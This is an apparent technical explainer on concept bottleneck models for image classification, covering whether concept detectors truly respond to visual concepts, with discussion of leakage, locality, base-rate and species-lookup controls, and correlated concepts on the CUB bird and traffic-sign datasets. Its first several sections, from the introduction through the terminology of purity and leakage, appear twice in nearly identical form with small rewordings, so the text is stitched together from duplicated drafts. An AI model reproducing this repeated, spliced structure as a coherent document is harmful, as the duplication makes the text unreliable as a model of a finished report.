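# Testing Whether a Model's Concept Predictions Represent the Visual Concept

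## What it means for a model to detect a visual concept

Deep neural networks classify images using thousands of unnamed internal numbers. Concept-based models first score an image for concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "yellow crown". They then use those scores to choose the class, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis. The part of the model that outputs the score for one concept is a concept detector. This design relies on the "yellow crown" detector responding to yellow crowns, but that detector can agree with the labels on nearly every test image without doing so.

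A detector can give a high probability for a concept without relying on the part of the image that would show it. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a standard concept bottleneck model on a bird photograph for which its "forehead: grey" detector gave a probability of 86.4%. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that maps how much each region of an image contributed to an output, and the map concentrated on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%. This is a single photograph, chosen to illustrate the fault, and Grad-CAM maps are approximate. Removing the head gives stronger evidence than the map, because the probability stayed above 80% with no forehead in the picture.

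### The concept bottleneck model

The model in that example is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. A network $g$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a vector of $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A class predictor $f$ then turns the scores into a class, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The scores are called a bottleneck because the class predictor receives nothing else from the image.

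In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $f$ is a single linear layer, so the score for a species is a weighted sum of concept scores, and anyone can see which concepts raised or lowered it. The step from image to concepts can't be inspected this way. In the standard design, a feature extractor produces a grid of vectors, roughly one per region of the image. The model averages the grid into a single vector, which mixes information about the beak, belly and background, and every concept detector uses that vector. Huang and colleagues suspect that this averaging causes the fault they found. Training does little to prevent the fault, since a concept label is a yes or no for the whole image and doesn't indicate where the concept is.

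Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the class from the true concept labels. The class predictor first receives the detectors' own scores at test time.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)$ over the training images. Here $L_Y$ is the error on the class $y$, $L_C$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count.

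With $\lambda$ close to zero, a joint model is an ordinary classifier whose middle layer has $k$ units. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds. Their joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network with no concepts. Concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4% for all three CBMs. Joint training lets the class error change the concept scores, which helps explain why the joint model classified species more accurately than the other two CBMs. It is also the reason to be wary of that improvement.

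A person can also correct a concept's score and rerun the class predictor, which the literature calls an intervention. For a black bird with a black beak, changing the size from "medium" to "large" might change the output from crow to raven. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true labels. On knee x-rays, where the model predicts an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour fixed every wing-colour score, and it took several such answers to see a large gain. Independently trained models gained most, as one would expect, since their class predictors had learned from true labels.

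### Embeddings, activation vectors and post-hoc models

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022) replaces the single number per concept with a vector. For each concept, the concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for "present", $c^+$, and one for "absent", $c^-$, and derives a probability $p$ from the pair. The class predictor receives the mixture $p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$. If $p$ is 0.1 but a person knows the concept is present, they set $p$ to 1 and the class predictor receives $c^+$ alone. The explanation shows only $p$, but the vectors differ from image to image and can hold much more information than whether the concept is present. This extra capacity is deliberate, because it lets the model stay accurate when the list of concepts is too short for the task.

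Researchers use a concept activation vector (CAV) to look for a concept in a network that wasn't trained on concepts. They collect images with and without the concept, record the network's internal activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, warns that such a direction can be meaningless and recommends training many CAVs for the same concept and checking that the results are consistent. *α-TCAV* (2026) models this uncertainty by treating the CAV as a random vector that depends on the sample of images used to train it.

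Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CAVs to turn a trained network $f$ into a CBM without changing $f$. They learned one vector $c_i$ per concept, from as few as 50 pairs of images, and defined the concept score as the projection of the image's embedding $f(x)$ onto that vector, $\langle f(x), c_i \rangle / \lVert c_i \rVert^2$. A sparse linear model then predicts the class from the scores. Where labelled images are lacking, the vector can come from the text encoder of a model such as CLIP, which places images and phrases in a common space. The paper also offers a hybrid version, which adds a second predictor that bypasses the concepts and works directly from the embedding. How much this predictor improves accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images in 100 classes, the post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% accuracy, the hybrid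 68.0% and the original network 70.1%. On birds, the three were within 2.4 points of each other.

### The bird dataset behind most of the tests

Most of the evidence on concept detectors comes from one dataset, usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr. Crowdworkers annotated each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour alone has 15 options. Five workers per image also marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts, and the median of their clicks became the final location. CUB is useful for testing concept detectors mainly because these part locations let a researcher check whether a "forehead" detector depends on the forehead. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the collection on which most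 of the networks in this literature were pretrained, so some of CUB's test images may have been in the pretraining data.

Few CBMs use the attributes as the workers gave them. Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and workers might describe the same belly as "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", every crow picture was given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Later work has mostly used the same method.

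The original annotations are instance-level labels, given to each photograph separately. Voting replaces them with class-level labels, which are identical for every photograph of a species. This removes some of the workers' mistakes but introduces others, for instance where males and females differ. It also changes what a detector has to learn. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which identifies the species can look up all 112 concepts in a table and score 100% on concept accuracy, without having to detect any of them in the photograph. The table would not work for the knee x-rays of Koh and colleagues, which have instance-level labels, because two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts.

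### Four claims about a concept score

Someone who says that a model detects grey foreheads may be claiming any of the following:

- The prediction matches the concept label.
- The score depends on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept.
- The score carries no information beyond the concept.
- The model's choice of class uses the score.

A detector can satisfy one of these criteria and fail another. Researchers have tested all of them, but they often use the same terms for different criteria.

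Koh and colleagues estimate the "alignment" between predicted and true concepts by concept accuracy on held-out images, so they count a detector as aligned if it matches the labels. They note in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed test set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also mean agreement with labels when they call a representation "aligned" or "faithful". To compute their Concept Alignment Score, they cluster test images by the model's representation of one concept and measure how uniform that concept's labels are within each cluster. For one clustering the score is $1 - H(C \mid \Pi)/H(C)$, where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the label $C$ and $H(C \mid \Pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster $\Pi$ is known. They average this score over concepts and numbers of clusters. If the label for Huang's photograph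 is "grey forehead", the detector that did not use the head counts as correct on either measure.

Papers use different terms for whether a concept score depends on the right evidence in the image. Huang and colleagues call a concept "trustworthy" if the model predicts it from the relevant region, and their concept trustworthiness score measures how often that happens. Saralajew and colleagues call a score "grounded" if it rests on visual evidence a person would recognise as the concept, and this report uses the word in the same sense. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give the most formal definition. They define the local region of a concept in an image as a minimal set of features, such as pixels, that is enough to predict the concept completely. A model respects locality if its prediction depends on nothing outside that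 region. They use "faithful" and "trustworthy" more broadly, for concept predictions that reveal how the model reached its answer, and they test for this by checking locality. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also uses the term "concept alignment", but one of its measures is the share of positive attribution that falls inside an outline of the concept, so "aligned" there refers to location and doesn't have the meaning Koh and colleagues give it.

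Locality is a weaker requirement than grounding. A "grey forehead" detector that responded to the shape of the forehead would satisfy locality without detecting the colour. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that every detector trivially satisfies locality when the concept's region is the whole image.

Purity and leakage are terms for whether a concept's score carries information about anything besides that concept. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) defines a concept's representation as pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as the concept's true label does. The true label is the baseline because real concepts are correlated. If birds with grey foreheads usually have grey crowns, even a perfect forehead detector helps predict grey crowns, so only information beyond what the true label provides counts as impurity. Leakage is a broader term that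 also includes information about the class.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by training single-concept CBMs on knee x-rays. A class predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained CBM, which used its own score for the same concept, had an error of 0.44 to 0.50. To do that much better, its score must contain information beyond the concept. The independently trained models had errors close to those obtained with the true values. Raman and colleagues insist on distinguishing leakage from locality, and I think they are right.

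## What it means for a model to detect a visual concept

Deep neural networks classify images using thousands of unnamed internal numbers. Concept-based models first score an image for concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "yellow crown". They then use those scores to choose a class, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis. The part of the model that outputs the score for one concept is called a concept detector. This design relies on the "yellow crown" detector responding to yellow crowns, but a detector can agree with the labels on nearly every test image without responding to the concept itself.

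A model's score for a concept can stay high even when the concept is not visible in the image. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a standard concept bottleneck model assigned "forehead: grey" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird. Grad-CAM, a method that maps approximately how much each region of an image contributed to an output, highlighted mainly the bird's underside. When the researchers removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%, so something other than a grey forehead kept it above 80%. This result is stronger evidence than the Grad-CAM map, but both come from a single illustrative photograph.

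### The concept bottleneck model

The model in that example is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. A network $g$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a vector of $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A class predictor $f$ then uses the scores to predict a class, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The scores are the "bottleneck" because the class predictor receives no other information from the image.

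In their bird model, $f$ is a single linear layer, so the score for a species is a weighted sum of concept scores, and anyone can see which concepts raised or lowered it. The step from image to concepts can't be inspected this way. In the standard design, a feature extractor produces a grid of vectors, roughly one per region of the image. The model averages these into a single vector, which mixes information about the beak, belly and background, and every concept detector works from that vector. Huang and colleagues suspect that this averaging causes the fault they found. Training does little to prevent the fault, since a concept label records only whether the concept is present in the image, not where it is.

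Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the class from the true concept labels. The class predictor first receives the detectors' own scores at test time.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)$ over the training images. Here $L_Y$ is the error on the class $y$, $L_C$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count.

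With $\lambda$ close to zero, a joint model is an ordinary classifier with $k$ units in its middle layer. The bird experiments used $\lambda = 0.01$. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, against 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network trained without concepts. Concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4% for all the CBMs. Joint training lets the class error change the concept scores, which is the reason to be wary of it and also helps to explain why it classified species more accurately than independent and sequential training.

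A person can correct a model's concept prediction by overwriting its score with the right value and running the class predictor again, which the literature calls an intervention. If someone changes the size of a black bird with a black beak from "medium" to "large", the output might change from crow to raven. Koh's team simulated interventions by copying in the true labels. On knee x-rays, where the model predicts an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour fixed every wing-colour score, and it took several such answers to produce a large gain. Independently trained models benefited most, which makes sense because their class predictors had learned from true labels.

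### Embeddings, activation vectors and post-hoc models

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022) replaces the single number per concept with a vector. For each concept, the concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for "present", $c^+$, and one for "absent", $c^-$, and derives a probability $p$ from the pair. The class predictor receives the mixture $p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$. If $p$ is 0.1 but a person knows that the concept is present, they can set $p$ to 1, and the class predictor then receives $c^+$ alone. The explanation shows only $p$, but the vectors differ from image to image and can hold much more information than whether the concept is present. This extra capacity is deliberate because it keeps the model accurate when the list of concepts is too short for the task.

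Researchers use a concept activation vector (CAV) to look for a concept in a network that wasn't trained on concepts. They collect images with and without the concept, record the network's internal activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The paper that introduced the method, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), warns that this direction can be meaningless and recommends repeating the training to check that the results are consistent. *α-TCAV* (2026) models the uncertainty in the CAV by treating it as a random vector that depends on which images were sampled.

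In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) used CAVs to turn a trained network into a CBM. They kept the original network fixed, learned one vector $v_i$ per concept from 50 pairs of images, and defined the concept score as the projection of the image's embedding $e(x)$ onto that vector, $\langle e(x), v_i \rangle / \lVert v_i \rVert^2$. A sparse linear model then predicts the class from the scores. When labelled images are lacking, the vector can come from the text encoder of a model such as CLIP, which places images and phrases in a common space. They also built a hybrid version with a second predictor that works directly from the embedding, bypassing the concepts. Its benefit depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, the post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% accuracy, the hybrid 68.0% and the original network 70.1%. On bird images,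 all three were within 2.4 points of each other.

### The bird dataset behind most of the tests

Most of the evidence on concept detectors comes from one dataset, CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and describe them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Crowdworkers annotated each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour alone has 15 options. Five workers per image also marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts, and the median of their clicks became the final location. These locations let a researcher check whether a "forehead" detector responds to the forehead, which few other datasets allow. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, which researchers commonly use to pretrain their networks, so some of CUB's test images may have been in the pretraining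 data.

Few CBMs use the attribute labels as the workers gave them. Each label came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and different workers might call the same belly "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow picture. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Later work has mostly followed them.

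The vote replaces instance-level labels, which workers gave to each photograph separately, with class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. Voting removes some of the workers' mistakes but introduces others, for instance where males and females differ. It also changes what a detector has to learn. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model which identifies the species can look up all 112 concepts in a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without detecting any of them in the photograph. Such a table would not work for the knee x-rays, which have instance-level labels, because two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts.

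### Four claims about a concept score

Someone who says that a model detects grey foreheads may be claiming any of the following:

- The prediction matches the concept label.
- The score depends on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept.
- The score carries no information beyond the concept.
- The model's choice of class uses the score.

A detector can satisfy one of these and fail another. Researchers have tests for all of them, and their names for them overlap badly.

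Koh and colleagues estimate the "alignment" between predicted and true concepts by concept accuracy on held-out images, so for them an aligned detector is one that matches the labels. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy if the test set is skewed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also use "aligned" and "faithful" to mean that a representation agrees with the labels. Their Concept Alignment Score clusters test images by their representation of one concept and measures how uniform the concept labels are within each cluster. For one clustering the score is $1 - H(C \mid \Pi)/H(C)$, where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the label $C$ and $H(C \mid \Pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster $\Pi$ is known. They average this over concepts and over numbers of clusters. If the photograph at the start of this section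 is labelled "grey forehead", the detector's prediction counts as correct in concept accuracy, even though the detector hardly needed the head to make it.

Researchers use different terms to describe whether a concept score depends on the right evidence in the image. Huang and colleagues call a concept "trustworthy" if the model predicts it from the relevant region, and their concept trustworthiness score measures how often that happens. Saralajew and colleagues use "grounded" for a score that rests on visual evidence a person would recognise as the concept, which is also what the word means here. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) give the most formal definition in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. They define the local region of a concept in an image as a minimal set of features, such as pixels, that suffices to predict the concept completely. A model respects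 locality if its prediction depends on nothing outside that region. They use "faithful" and "trustworthy" more broadly, for concept predictions that reveal how the model reached its answer, and they use locality to test for this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) measures "concept alignment" partly by the share of positive attribution that falls inside an outline of the concept, so "aligned" there refers to location rather than concept accuracy.

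Locality is a weaker requirement than grounding. A "grey forehead" detector that responded to the forehead's shape rather than its colour would still satisfy locality. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that when the concept's region is the whole image, every detector satisfies locality trivially.

Purity and leakage are the terms used for whether a score carries information about anything besides its concept. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) treats a concept's representation as pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as the concept's true label does. The true label is the baseline because real concepts are correlated. If birds with grey foreheads usually have grey crowns, even a perfect forehead detector gives some information about crowns, and only a departure from that amount makes it impure. Leakage is a broader term that also covers information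 about the class.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed leakage by training CBMs on knee x-rays with only one concept each. A class predictor that received the concept's true value had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained CBM, using its own score for the concept, had an error of 0.44 to 0.50. A gap that large means the score contains information about the grade beyond the concept. The independently trained models had errors close to those of the predictor that received true values.

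"Faithful" is also used in this sense. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats leakage as a cause of unfaithfulness. Its example is a detector for "athletic performance" whose scores separated by predicted class early in training, while its concept error was still large. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise contrasts "faithful concept detection" with activations that encode class signals outside the intended meaning. But leakage and dependence on the wrong region can occur separately. A detector could depend only on the forehead and still output 0.95 for one grey-headed species and 0.85 for another, which helps the class predictor tell them apart. Another detector could output only yes or no, but base its output on the background.

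The class decision in a plain CBM has to use the concept scores, because the class predictor has no other input. In a CEM or a hybrid post-hoc CBM, the decision can bypass them, and Saralajew and colleagues treat such a bypass as a failure even when the scores are grounded. For CAVs, the usual measure of whether the class decision uses a concept is the TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV would raise the output for that class. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, relay a case in which this score misleads. A network learns to tell vertical from horizontal lines using data in which the vertical lines are red and the horizontal ones green. Colour gets a high TCAV score even if the network relies on line direction.

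Another way to test whether a CBM uses its concepts is to replace their predicted values with the true ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this should improve the model's answers if it relies on the meaning of its concepts. When Koh and colleagues did this with one of their joint models, trained on x-rays with little weight on the concept labels, it got slightly worse. A failure like that is stronger evidence than a success, which shows that the class predictor responds sensibly to the corrected value but doesn't show where the detector's original value came from.

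### Reading and correcting a concept

A proxy (a feature that tends to occur with the concept and that the detector uses in its place) may do no harm if someone only wants the name of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign when the concepts do not cover everything the task needs. A proxy becomes a problem when a person treats the score as a reason. A reader who sees "forehead: grey, 86%" among the reasons for a classification will assume that the head is visible, that it is grey, and that the answer would be less certain if a branch covered it. The headless photograph shows that the last assumption is wrong, but the reader cannot tell this from the score.

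Correcting a concept score can also change the class prediction in a way the person didn't intend. In sequential and joint training, the class predictor learns how to weigh each score from the detectors' own outputs. Suppose the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species from all over the bird. The class predictor then learns to weigh it as evidence of species. If a person changes the score after looking only at the beak, the model still uses it as if it summarized the whole bird. Saralajew's team make this argument without testing corrections. The simulated corrections on CUB do not settle the question either, because their "true" values were class-level labels. They show what happens when someone supplies the typical attributes of the species rather than those visible in the photograph.

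## Finding how accurate a detector can be without the concept

A concept accuracy of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what a detector with no access to the concept would score on the same images. The direct way to find out is to build such a detector as a control. If a trained detector scores no higher than the control, its accuracy is no evidence that it responds to the concept. It may still respond to it, because a detector that responds to yellow crowns and one that identifies the species and infers the crown colour can both score 97%. A score above the control rules out only the shortcut that control uses, so it's worth building several controls that use different shortcuts.

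### Always giving the same answer

The simplest control ignores the image and always gives the more common answer. If the concept's base rate (the share of images that have it) is $b$, this control's accuracy is the larger of $b$ and $1-b$. For most concepts in CUB, the more common answer is "absent".

To choose the 112 class-level concepts, Koh and colleagues kept only attributes present in at least 10 of the 200 species, so the rarest concepts have a base rate of about 5%. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), the concepts form 28 mutually exclusive groups, such as wing colour and size. If that holds exactly, a species can have at most 28 of the 112 concepts, and the average base rate is at most 25%. A detector that always answers "absent" is then correct at least 75% of the time on average, and about 95% of the time on the rarest concepts.

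The average is about five points higher for instance-level labels, because workers often marked a concept in a photograph that the majority vote had removed from the species. This follows from the rate and direction of disagreement that Saralajew and colleagues report. Always answering "absent" should therefore score at least 70% on these labels. Base rates vary widely between attributes. *DiConStruct* (2024), which presents a method for explaining a classifier through concepts, gives 83.75% for black eyes, 56.11% for a bill shorter than the head and 26.48% for a black nape. For black eyes, the control should always answer "present".

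These base rates help explain two results that seem to conflict. Saralajew's team trained a standard CBM on the instance-level labels and measured a concept accuracy of 80.2% but an AUC-ROC of only 64.0%. AUC-ROC is the probability that a detector gives a random image with the concept a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.

A detector can have high accuracy while missing most of the images that show a concept. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images show the concept, so always answering "absent" is 80% accurate. A detector that answers "present" for 30 images, 20 of them correctly, misses 180 images and raises 10 false alarms. Its accuracy is 81%, although it found only a tenth of the images with the concept. When a concept is rare, correct "absent" answers can make up most of the accuracy. AUC-ROC compares images that have the concept with images that lack it, so the base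 rate doesn't affect it. The CBM's 80.2% accuracy is at most about ten points above that of always answering "absent", and it could be below it, depending on the exact base rate.

Accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order. In the same experiment, a model whose detectors each saw only a small patch of the image had a concept accuracy of 74.8%, lower than the CBM's, but an AUC-ROC of 70.2%, higher than the CBM's. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses AUC-ROC instead of accuracy for this reason. Another remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on images with the concept and the share on images without it, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

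A detector can be useful even when it is less accurate than a constant answer. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that detects signs of pain in sheep's faces. Most sheep are not in pain, so always predicting the most common state of each facial region is right 86.9% of the time, while the model was right 80.1% of the time. But the model's balanced recall, the share of cases it found when every state counts equally, was 56.3%, compared with 42.9% for the constant answer. The model was less accurate on healthy faces but found more of the signs that a vet would want to know about. The paper recommends reporting each concept's recall beside its base rate and number of examples.

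### Recognising the class and looking up its concepts

High AUC-ROC or balanced accuracy doesn't rule out the species lookup table described earlier. On class-level labels, the table scores 100% on both metrics too if every species is recognized correctly. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the useful control is an ordinary species classifier followed by the table.

Its concept accuracy is easy to work out. If the classifier names the right species for a share $a$ of images, and a wrongly chosen species agrees with the right one on a share $s$ of concepts, the control scores

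$$a + (1-a)\,s.$$

The standard network that Koh and colleagues trained without concepts classified 82.5% of the birds correctly. Two species with at most 28 concepts each can differ on at most 56 of the 112, so $s$ is at least 50% and the control scores at least 91%. In practice it would score higher, because classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike and so share more concepts. If the confused species agree on about 82% of their concepts, the control reaches 96.9%, the best concept accuracy among the CBMs in that paper. We therefore can't tell from their accuracy whether those CBMs learned the concepts properly.

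Even very coarse class information can improve accuracy. In the *DiConStruct* figures, 48.7% of all birds have a "perching-like" shape, so always predicting "absent" is right 51.3% of the time. The shape is present in 76.9% of warblers and 44.6% of other birds. A control given only whether the bird is a warbler, which predicts "present" for warblers and "absent" for other birds, is right 58.1% of the time. The gain can be far larger when the control distinguishes all 200 species.

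Instance-level labels weaken this control less than one might hope. CUB's class-level and instance-level labels agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so a perfect species recogniser that predicted each species' typical concepts would match the workers' labels about 82% of the time. The CBM that Saralajew's team trained on the workers' labels matched 80.2%. In a similar comparison between real models, the team found that a CBM trained on class-level labels matched 81.1% of the workers' labels, against about 80% for the CBM trained on the workers' labels. So on CUB a detector can describe individual photographs slightly better by learning what is typical of each species than by learning from the photographs' own labels.

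*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) gives some reason to think a network would take this route. It trained linear classifiers on features from a ResNet18, a common image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet. On average, the classifiers were much better at predicting the bird species than the 112 concepts. When the species is easier to read from the features than the concept, and the species determines the label, training does little to push the network to learn the concept. This argument only covers what training favors, so finding out what a given detector does requires tests on the images themselves.

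Comparing a detector with this control on AUC-ROC requires graded scores. The control's score for a concept is the total probability the classifier assigns to species that have it. For example, if the classifier gives 70% to a species with a yellow crown and 30% to one without, the control's score for "yellow crown" is 0.7. The detector and the control should use the same backbone, training images and preprocessing, because otherwise a difference in AUC-ROC could come from one network being better overall.

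### Using a correlated concept

A detector can also score well on one concept by detecting another that usually has the same label. Suppose "blue forehead" and "blue crown" have the same label in 950 of 1,000 images. A detector that recognises blue foreheads perfectly would be 95% accurate if its output were used as the prediction for "blue crown", but it would be wrong on all 50 images where the labels differ.

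The overall accuracy hides this because the 50 images make up only 5% of the test set, so errors on them can lower the total by at most five points. Reporting accuracy on them separately would show it.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) tests whether a detector responds to its own concept. For each pair of concepts, it divides the test images into "dependent" samples, where both concepts are present or both absent, and "independent" samples, where only one is present. A detector that responds to its own concept should have about the same accuracy on both sets. The paper compares balanced accuracies so that a difference in base rates between the sets would not produce a gap.

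Five copies of an Inception-v3 network were trained on CUB to predict its 112 concepts, following the setup of Koh and colleagues. The most strongly correlated pairs were the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly. Accuracy on independent samples fell as the correlation rose. For concepts that rarely occur together, accuracy was instead lower on the dependent samples. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sample was largest for correlations near 1 and −1, as one would expect if each detector relied on evidence for the other concept. But of the about 5,100 pairs that could be evaluated, 4,011 had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2, and only 119 were above 0.6.

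The test matters most for strongly correlated concepts, but few images show one such concept without the other. The researchers met this problem with a dataset of 50,000 images of German traffic signs, for which they defined 43 concepts such as colours, shapes and numbers. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough images of each kind to compute an accuracy. For instance, an octagonal shape and the word "stop" occur only on the stop sign, so no test image can show whether a detector tells them apart.

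Heidemann and colleagues examined one traffic-sign pair, the digits 1 and 2, whose correlation was 0.64. The detector for 2 was less accurate on independent samples than on correlated ones, while the detector for 1 was about equally accurate on both. This suggested that the detector for 2 had not learned its digit. But when they edited the images, removing the 1 barely changed either detector's score, while removing the 2 changed both, which suggested that the detector for 1 had failed instead. They suggest that the detectors relied on more complicated combinations of features, which comparing two concepts at a time can't capture. A small gap in accuracy between correlated and independent samples is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned its concept.

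#### Controlling the correlation

Real datasets rarely contain the images needed for this test, so the same researchers generated their own. Each image showed two to four objects drawn from six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Size, material and colour varied at random. The researchers could set how often two shapes appeared together in training, then test on images where the shapes were uncorrelated. A full training set had 10,000 images, and they trained three networks for each condition.

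The first tests used the torus and the icosphere. Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it began to drop at a lower correlation. With a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training set did not reveal the problem, but comparing dependent and independent samples did, as did removing the icosphere from the image.

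They then trained on all 15 pairs of shapes with a correlation of 1, so that the two shapes always appeared together or not at all. These are some of the results on uncorrelated test images:

| Pair always together in training | Accuracy on first shape | Accuracy on second shape | Lowest accuracy on any other shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 97.6% (cylinder) |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% (cylinder) |
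| Cylinder and cone | 44.5% | 98.5% | 74.2% (cube) |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 82.3% (sphere) |

In most of these cases the network learned the more distinctive shape and used it for both labels. With the cube and sphere, it partly learned each. The last column was surprising because those shapes were not correlated with anything. The researchers suspected that similar shapes share features inside the network, so a network that never learns what a cube looks like also lacks some of what it needs to recognize cylinders. Training a separate network for each concept supported this. When the cube and torus always appeared together, separate training raised accuracy on the cylinder by 21.1 points. It did not help the cube, because the network could still use the torus to predict the cube's label.

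When the training data included some independent samples, giving them more weight improved accuracy on the correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.88 between torus and icosphere, weighting each independent sample 12 times as heavily raised icosphere accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%. Each of these datasets had one correlated pair, while CUB has over a hundred, and the same CUB image can be an independent sample for one pair and a dependent sample for another.

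#### How well several other concepts can predict one

With more than one concept to borrow from, a detector may not need a close match. Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Suppose that the true values of some concepts are known and the aim is to predict another concept, $j$. Collect $s$ rules of the form "if concept $i$ has value $r$, then concept $j$ has value $q$". Each rule must be right at least $1-\alpha$ of the time when it applies, and must apply to at least a share $\beta$ of images. Theorem 6.1 states that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

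$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs the predictor, which checks the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and outputs "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ covers the cases in which a rule applies but gives the wrong answer, and $(1-\beta)^s$ covers the cases in which no rule applies. With ten rules that are each right 95% of the time and each apply to 30% of images, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.078$, so the predictor would be at least 92% accurate without using the concept itself.

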